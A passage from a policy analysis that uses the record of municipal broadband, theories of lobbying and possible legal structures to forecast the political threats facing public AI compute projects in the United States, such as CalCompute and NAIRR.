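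| Federal measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on public compute |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | The Senate removed it | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | In force, with guidance on the BEAD money late | Possible loss of grants |
| Federal Trade Commission statement, July 2026 | Proposed | None directly |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, under revision | Could weaken CalCompute's proposed funding |

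The courts have decided little. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, but before any court ruled, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker law based on notices. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, told the commission it has no authority to do this.

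### Campaign money and public opinion

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections. The campaign group Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it wanted a single national standard in place of separate state laws. Meta funded its own groups for state races. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger AI safeguards.

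These groups did not name public ownership of compute among their aims, but their spending shows that the industry can fund a political campaign when it thinks its interests are at stake. Leading the Future's initial commitments were more than sixty times what telecoms companies and their associations gave North Carolina candidates between 2006 and 2011. The spending did not bring a clear victory. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in November that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the election results could bring a federal standard but will not end the differences between state laws.

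Polls on AI regulation are a poor guide to support for public AI. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, nearly six in ten American adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and about six in ten had little or no confidence in its ability to do so effectively. Neither question was about government-run AI, and people who hold both views might want a public alternative to private companies or might doubt that the government could run one. A useful poll would describe a specific service and its cost, since Colorado's voters approved general permission for municipal broadband far more easily than they approved $150 million in bonds for it.

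### Opposition to data centres

Local opposition to data centres crosses party lines. The Associated Press's *In a Divided America, Left and Right Unite to Oppose Data Centers* (2026) describes a meeting in Murdock, Nebraska, where conservative farmers and the Sierra Club sided against labour leaders who wanted the construction jobs. Residents worried about farmland and water. They also worried about electricity bills, although Nebraska's electric utilities are publicly owned or cooperative. The surrounding county has paused data centre development for twelve months.

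Other governments have adopted or proposed similar pauses. Baltimore County's council voted unanimously in February to stop issuing data centre permits until as late as the end of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). In Michigan, two Republican state senators proposed a statewide pause on new data centres until April 2027 (MichiganVotes, *2026 Senate Bill 1018*, 2026). PYMNTS counted at least ten states besides Maine with bills to temporarily ban or restrict construction. Tech Policy Press' *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026) says that only a fairly small share of data centre bills have become law, but some states now let or require local governments to regulate the sites through zoning. ALEC's 2026 policy opposes moratoria but also says that other electricity customers should not pay for the power that large data centres need.

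These objections concern a data centre's local effects, which depend more on its size than on who owns it, so they apply to public sites as well as private ones. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the server and cooling, a cluster of 5,000 chips needs 7 megawatts. One of the European Union's proposed gigafactories, with 100,000 chips, would need about 140 megawatts. A university can often fit the smaller cluster into an existing building, but the larger one needs its own site and a major grid connection.

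State universities may also be able to build despite local rules. The University of California is generally exempt from local zoning when it uses its own land for university purposes, so a county pause would probably not stop it from building CalCompute there. A statewide pause might stop it, depending on how the law defined a data centre.

The University of Michigan has already met this kind of resistance. In 2024 it announced plans for a $1.25 billion computing centre in Ypsilanti Township with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a federal laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. Residents objected to the weapons work and to the centre's demand for power and water, and the township's board formally opposed the site in 2025. The university does not need the township's zoning approval, so opponents have instead pressed the university's board and state officials. Legal immunity protects such a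 project from a local veto, but the state legislators who fund it can still respond to voters who oppose it.

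## Which parts of the broadband record apply to AI compute

Cable and telephone companies have fought municipal networks since the late 1990s, while chip and cloud companies have mostly helped supply public AI compute. Economic theories of lobbying can explain both responses and help predict which public AI projects companies will resist later.

### Why a few companies out-lobby many residents

A law that helps a group also helps members who did nothing to get it passed, so each member has a reason to leave the lobbying to others. The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of lobbying on this problem. *Collective action* (Olson, 2008) compares groups of different sizes. If two firms gain equally from a law, each keeps half the benefit of any lobbying it pays for. In a group of a million, each member keeps only a millionth and has no reason to lobby. Large groups can still organise if they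 have "selective incentives", which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Farm organisations in several countries, for instance, deduct their dues from the rebates that farm cooperatives pay. Olson says that people who want to enter a closed market almost never have such incentives. A city that has not yet built a network is in that position, because it has no subscribers to organise.

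The losses from a broadband ban fit this pattern. In Wilson's simulation, a ban on municipal networks costs consumers and cities $27 billion over ten years. That is roughly $21 a year for each of about 130 million American households, which is hardly enough to justify spending an evening at a legislative hearing. Private companies gain $23 billion, and a few of them sell most of the country's broadband connections.

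Oliver (2014), in *Paradox of Group Size*, points out that size can also help a group, because a larger group has more resources and more people who might volunteer. In Fort Collins, a citizens' group with $15,000 beat a campaign that spent about $900,000. The group needed only some committed volunteers, because everyone else could take part simply by voting. Residents have no such vote on a bill in a state legislature.

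Olson's theory explains who lobbies. George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually ask for limits on new competitors rather than cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then share it. In return, an industry gives the party in power "votes and resources", and it gives more when the people who would lose from the policy are organised too.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened railways mainly on short trips, and states with longer average rail journeys allowed heavier trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Length of rail journey, road quality and the number of farm trucks together explained about half the variation between states in the limits for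 four-wheel trucks, and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler's second test, on occupational licensing, gave weaker results, with over half of the estimates statistically insignificant. The theory is therefore better at identifying which industries will want protection than at predicting which laws will pass.

### When a ban is worth seeking

A simple condition describes a company's choice. It seeks a ban when:

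p × s × V > C

V is the profit the ban would protect for the whole industry, and s is the company's share of it. The company's lobbying raises the chance of a ban by p and costs C.

North Carolina has about 3 per cent of the country's population, so its proportional share of Wilson's $23 billion is about $690 million. Telecoms companies and their associations gave $1.6 million to the state's candidates between 2006 and 2011, according to Government Technology's *Did Money Influence North Carolina Broadband Bill*. For companies acting together (s = 1), the contributions were worth making if they raised the chance of a ban by more than 0.23 percentage points.

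The two figures cover different places and periods. Wilson simulated a complete ban over ten years, whereas House Bill 129 set conditions and exempted existing networks. The companies' contributions also served their other interests in the state, and the total excludes what they paid lobbyists. If the law protected only a tenth as much profit and the full campaign cost ten times as much as the contributions, the companies would have needed to raise the bill's chances of passing by 23 points to break even, which is much harder.

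Even so, the first calculation makes the law look like a bargain. *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) gives a reason to distrust such bargains. Only one in four of the earlier studies it reviewed supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes, and its own analysis found little relationship between money and votes after allowing for differences between legislators and their constituents. If companies could buy laws at North Carolina's apparent price, they would spend far more. A majority is harder to obtain, and the companies lacked one until the 2010 election. The condition is therefore more useful for ranking public projects by the opposition they will attract than for predicting when a law will pass.

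It also omits the company's other options. A company can cut its prices, donate services or become the public project's supplier. It will seek a ban only if that is more profitable. Cable companies had few such options, because a city that builds its own network has little to buy from them.

### How the two markets differ

| Feature | Municipal broadband | Public AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Life of the asset | Decades for fibre | About five years for chips at the frontier, longer for lighter work |
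| Scale needed | One town | One server to run a model, thousands of chips for research, about 100,000 for a gigafactory |
| Market | Local, street by street | National or global |
| Reliance on incumbents as suppliers | Low | High |
| Customers at risk | Most subscribers come from an incumbent | Few for research, many for a public chatbot |
| Who decides | State legislature | State legislature for state projects, Congress and the president for federal ones |
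| Visible local benefit | Faster or cheaper service at home | Mostly research, which residents rarely see |

Losing the same revenue reduces a cable company's profit more than an AI company's. Serving one more household costs a cable company little, so when a customer paying $80 a month leaves, its profit falls by nearly $80 a month. It also cannot move the line to another house. An AI company that loses a user no longer has to supply that user's computing, and it can sell the chip time to someone else while demand is strong.

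A national market also gives companies less reason to lobby one state at a time. Stigler found that occupations with national markets, such as engineering and college teaching, were mostly unlicensed or only partly licensed, since employers could recruit elsewhere. A law that stopped Ohio's cities from offering a chatbot would not stop Ohioans from using one hosted in another state. AI companies would gain more from a federal rule, and they have directed much of their political spending towards national standards.

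Incumbents' role as suppliers makes them less hostile to public AI compute but creates a danger of dependence on them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) traces this dependence through each stage of production. ASML is uniquely important in the most advanced chip-making equipment, TSMC is central to making the chips, and a few Korean and American firms supply their memory. Nvidia combines leading chips with software that many developers already use. Stigler's objection to cash subsidies, that new firms will enter the market and share the money, is weaker here because new firms cannot easily enter these markets. Public spending on AI therefore suits the existing suppliers well.

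### Forecasts for the four public forms

Public AI projects face four main threats. Laws may ban them, governments may underfund them, rules may confine them to research, or private suppliers may control the prices and terms of projects that survive. The forecasts below are judgements for the United States up to the end of 2030.

| Public form | Private profit at risk | Likeliest threat |
|---|---|---|
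| Research cluster | Small | Budget starvation |
| Systems for government agencies | Moderate | Dependence on vendors |
| AI service open to everyone | Large if people use it | Restriction to research, if it first finds money |
| Frontier-scale training | Large only if the model is competitive | Budget starvation |

Research clusters put little private profit at risk. NAIRR's computing power, equal to about 5,000 H100 chips, would cost $131 million a year to rent at $3 an hour per chip. If researchers without free access would rent only a fifth of it, cloud companies lose $26 million a year in sales, and less in profit. Buying the equivalent hardware at $300,000 for an eight-chip server would bring suppliers about $188 million. The suppliers that gain and the cloud companies that lose are partly different firms, but none has much reason to fund lobbying for a ban. Universities would also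 fight a ban, and they are few, organised and experienced at lobbying. The risk to research clusters is that legislators will spend the money on something else.

A research cluster would attract more opposition if it rented spare time to companies. A federal grant regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, already bars recipients from using grant-funded equipment to undercut private companies' fees unless a federal statute allows it. A cluster whose chips cost it $2.14 an hour would still have to charge about $3 if that were the private price. North Carolina's price floor is based on a private company's costs, while the federal one is based on private prices. The federal rule covers services provided for a fee, so it appears not to apply to free research time. It also applies only while the federal government keeps an interest in the equipment.

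Government agencies are valuable customers for AI companies, but banning public systems is a poor way to win their business. Suppose a state would pay one of five equally strong AI companies $72 million a year at full price for its employees' subscriptions. A ban on the state's own system would give each company a one-in-five chance of the contract, worth $14.4 million a year on average. A company that instead beat both its private rivals and the state's system by offering half price would receive $36 million a year. In broadband, a town usually has only one or two large incumbents, so fewer companies share the benefit of a ban.

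Agencies will therefore most likely sign a series of attractive contracts that leave them with little capacity of their own. The University of California is a small example. In November 2026 it announced another deal to give students ChatGPT before it had settled the purchasing terms, inewsource reported, while it was considering its own data centres. The university could have bargained harder if it had already had a working alternative.

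The condition looks most like broadband's when an AI service is open to everyone. If a state service took 500,000 subscribers from companies charging $20 a month, those companies would lose $1.2 billion in revenue over ten years. If half of that were profit, they would lose $600 million in profit, close to North Carolina's share of Wilson's estimate. These subscriber and profit figures are invented, and a real service might mostly attract people who use free products. But the example shows how quickly companies would have reason to oppose a popular service.

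Companies would probably not ask for a complete ban on public AI. Limiting it to research and government use would remove it as a competitor and let universities keep what they have. That would divide the opposition, much as the exemptions in House Bill 129 did. NSFNET had a similar limit, although it came from the National Science Foundation rather than from private competitors.

Some states would hardly need a new law to restrict public AI. The Iowa Legislature's *State agencies and political subdivisions not to compete with private enterprise* forbids public bodies to sell or offer services to the public that private enterprise also offers, unless a statute, rule, ordinance or regulation specifically authorises it. A state agency would need such permission to open a chatbot to the public, though a city might be able to authorise itself by ordinance. Public universities have more freedom,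 because the Iowa Board of Regents lets them compete with private business if the activity helps their education, research, extension or service mission. Each university has a committee to review cases. In the year the board reported on, the University of Iowa approved one proposal, and Iowa State University approved two and denied one. These rules already come close to a research-only rule for public AI.

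In theory, public frontier-scale training threatens the largest profits, since a leading model that anyone could use for free would hurt every company selling one. But a public body is unlikely to produce such a model, and companies have no need to lobby for a ban on something that will probably fall behind. They can more easily take part as suppliers. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes companies selling governments "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models. It compares this with the twentieth-century oil concessions, under which countries in the Middle East kept formal sovereignty while foreign companies controlled production. The comparison is imperfect, as Yew and colleagues accept, because oil companies bought access to a country's resource and AI companies mostly sell theirs. But it shows how a government can own a project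 and still lack the knowledge to run it alone.

The chance that a state expressly bars its public universities from running a shared research cluster by the end of 2030 is, at a rough estimate, 5 per cent. The chance that a state passes a new law restricting the AI services that public bodies offer to the general public is perhaps 15 per cent, and would be higher if more such services existed.

### Could public AI fail without any lobbying?

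A rival forecast is that public AI will fail whatever the companies do, because it costs too much and becomes obsolete too quickly. The broadband record partly supports this. *Municipal Broadband Proponents Falsely Claim No Harm to Taxpayers* (Bolema, 2020) relies on the disputed first version of Yoo's review, in which most municipal projects did not earn enough to repay their debt within the network's useful life. Bolema argues that such a record would presumably scare off a private company's investors. Tennessee's networks have done better, but several cities lost their networks without a ban.

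Training AI models adds costs that fibre does not have. According to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), one training run on 3,000 GPUs costs about $1.6 million at commodity cloud prices. Roughly 30 per cent of that goes on overhead such as hardware failures and saving and restoring the work. At that scale, hardware fails about every ten hours. A public team would pay this for each serious attempt, including those that produce a poor model.

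Public hosting may also be unnecessary, because private companies already host open-weight models cheaply and a state could buy access. *If open source is to win, it must go public* argues that this hosting can disappear and that developers can change their licences. It also points out that public computing already supports much of the work on open models. For example, researchers trained BLOOM, an open language model, on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. These are good arguments for research machines and for keeping a fallback, but they do not show that every state needs its own host while several private ones compete.

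The evidence against the rival forecast is strongest for modest projects. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) reports experiments in which AI-based public services ran effectively on their operators' own machines "within modest computational and financial constraints". Because these were the researchers' own trials, they are better evidence of technical cost than of whether officials would keep paying for the services or the public would use them. Older hardware also stays useful for longer than progress at the frontier suggests. *Photons = Tokens* argues that Nvidia's previous Hopper chips, which include the H100, remain strong competitors because their owners have already paid for them. This advantage is smaller where electricity is limited, since newer chips do more work with the same power.

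Cost alone can explain failure at the frontier, and it can explain why a research programme shrinks without organized opposition, as Britain's did in 2024. But it does not explain why the cable association and its allies spent heavily in Fort Collins. If companies had been sure the network would fail, they would have had less reason to stop it, though even a failing competitor can take customers for several years. Lobbying and cost can also reinforce each other. When opponents limit a service's reach or funding, it stays small and then looks expensive per user, as Direct File did.

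California's 2026 budget is a difficult case for both accounts. CalCompute received nothing, while state funding for the University of California rose by 7 per cent, according to the *UC statement on 2026–27 final state budget* (2026). The state was short of money but kept funding research institutions, and no company is known to have lobbied against the cluster. The simplest explanation is that the university already had students, staff and patients across the state who would notice a cut, while CalCompute had no users.

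### Legal structures for public AI compute

Who owns a project determines who can close it and who will defend it. The ratings below are judgements of how well each ownership structure would withstand the four threats.

| Structure | Ban | Budget starvation | Restriction to research | Dependence on vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutionally independent state university | Strong for research | Some | Little | Some |
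| Joint authority | Little | Some | Some | Some |
| Interstate compact | Strong against one state | Little | Some | Some |
| Federal corporation | Strong against states, little against Congress | Strong if it earns revenue | Little | Some |
| Cooperative | Some | Strong if members pay | Strong | Little |
| Existing public utility | Little | Strong | Some | Some |

**State universities.** California's constitution gives the Regents, who govern the University of California, "full powers of organization and government", with limited exceptions. The legislature would have difficulty stopping the university from running a computer for its own research. A law against selling AI services to the public would be more likely to bind the university, because the legislature can still apply general laws to it, refuse it money, or ask voters to amend the constitution. Congress can also attach conditions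 to federal grants. Faculty, students and medical researchers would defend the computer, but mainly to protect their own access. Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025) quoted Hanna Hajishirzi, a computer scientist who works with the Allen Institute for AI, hoping that such resources would reach more than "a few nonprofit companies or only a few universities". Independent researchers may therefore want CalCompute to have access rules that the university alone does not set.

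Several cities, colleges or agencies can create a joint authority under state law. The state can usually dissolve one made up of its own cities, under *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh*. Including private universities, as Empire AI does, makes a takeover harder because the state does not own those members. A shared machine also provides what Olson called a selective incentive, because an institution that stops contributing can lose its computing time. CENIC, which connects California's schools, colleges and universities, already shares AI computing with its members. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* draws two principles from Elinor Ostrom's studies of shared resources, that members' contributions should match what they use and that the people affected by the rules should be able to change them. A group that follows these principles should have more members willing to defend it.

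An interstate compact binds its members like a contract, and one with Congress's consent has the force of federal law. In *West Virginia ex rel. Dyer v. Sims* (1951), the Supreme Court held that a state could not nullify its compact obligations on its own. But in *New York v. New Jersey* (2023), it let New Jersey leave a compact whose text did not address withdrawal. A computing compact would therefore need an explicit rule requiring several years' notice before a state withdraws. Each legislature would still have to appropriate its share of the money, and Congress could pass a conflicting law. Universities in every member state would support the compact, which should help if one governor turns against it.

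A federal corporation would work like the Tennessee Valley Authority. States could not ban it, because valid federal law overrides state law, but Congress could abolish it or limit its customers, as it limited the authority's territory in 1959. A president may also have influence. President Trump dismissed several of the authority's directors in 2025, which left its board without a quorum. The authority can fund itself from electricity sales, but an AI corporation that gave researchers free computing time would have no such income and would have to ask Congress for money every year. To avoid that, it would need to sell computing to agencies or businesses, which would bring it into conflict with cloud companies.

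A state could restrict an AI compute cooperative by statute, as it can a broadband cooperative, but could not reorganise it as it can a city. Section 253 of federal telecoms law would not help the cooperative, because it protects telecommunications services and not AI. Right-to-compute laws may help. Montana's act protects people's ability to own computers privately, which should cover a cooperative more clearly than a city, though a later legislature could amend the act. Members would choose who may use the machine and would have a direct reason to defend it. However, a small cooperative has little bargaining power with Nvidia or a cloud company. Its capacity would count as public AI compute only if a public body paid for it and allocated it.

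A city electric utility already has power, sites, bonds and paying customers, and it could install chips without asking the city for a yearly appropriation. But the state can limit it to electricity. Nebraska shows that legislators can protect public power for decades while forbidding its use in a new market. The utility's customers and workers would fight to keep the electric company, but they would have less reason to fight for its AI service unless it lowered their bills. Critics would also ask whether electricity customers were carrying its risks.

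*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) also limits Congress's power over all state-owned projects. The Supreme Court held that Congress may not issue direct orders to state legislatures, so a federal law that singled out states and forbade them to own AI computers would face a serious challenge. Congress could more easily use grant conditions, as the disputes over BEAD showed. A public project's success would not protect it from preemption in court. The Supreme Court said in *Nixon* that the question of preemption "does not turn on the merits of municipal telecommunications services", a passage Singer quotes in *Do Municipal Broadband Networks Stimulate or Crowd Out Private Investment?*.

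None of the six structures removes dependence on vendors. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, warns that national AI programmes tend to concentrate their purchases on a few favoured companies, and that a public cooperative moves control over access from investors to whoever writes its allocation rules. A public cluster that ran only closed models would leave the model companies in charge of what users could do. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends open standards, portable workloads, and contract terms that protect data and model weights. A public owner could include these requirements in its first purchase contract, when it has the most bargaining power, and test whether they work by regularly practising moving a service to another supplier.

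### What would show the forecast wrong

The research forecast would be wrong if a state barred its universities from running shared AI clusters that served only researchers. Cloud companies campaigning against NAIRR's legislation or the NSF's AI hubs would also count against it, because the forecast rests on the condition that they have little to gain. Evidence that private lobbying kept CalCompute out of the 2026 budget would be a bigger problem for the forecast, since it would mean that companies fight small public clusters before those clusters have any customers.

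CalCompute will provide an early test of this forecast. The volunteer report is due on 1 January 2027, the governor must propose a budget by 10 January, and the legislature must pass one by 15 June. It would fit the forecast if the legislature approved funding for safety testers and academics and the industry did not organise against it. If the legislature paid for a service open to every Californian and the AI companies stayed neutral, the explanation that companies oppose public services when they stand to lose customers would need revising.

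The forecast that state agencies will depend on their vendors would be wrong if several large states moved most of their employees from commercial subscriptions to open-weight models on public machines and kept them there after a change of governor. Buying some servers would not disprove it, because agencies might still use the commercial product for nearly everything.

The clearest test of the lobbying theory would be a public AI service that won a million regular users from paid products and kept them for three years. If no company sought to limit its users, prices or funding in that time, broadband would be a poor guide to public AI. A ban on such a service before it had any users would also contradict the forecast, because the restriction would have come earlier than predicted.

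For frontier-scale training, the forecast would be wrong if a public body kept a model no more than six months behind the best private ones for several years, with funding that survived a change of government. The rival forecast about cost is broader, and would gain support if research clusters with secure budgets, heavy use and no organised opponents still closed because they could not afford to replace their chips.
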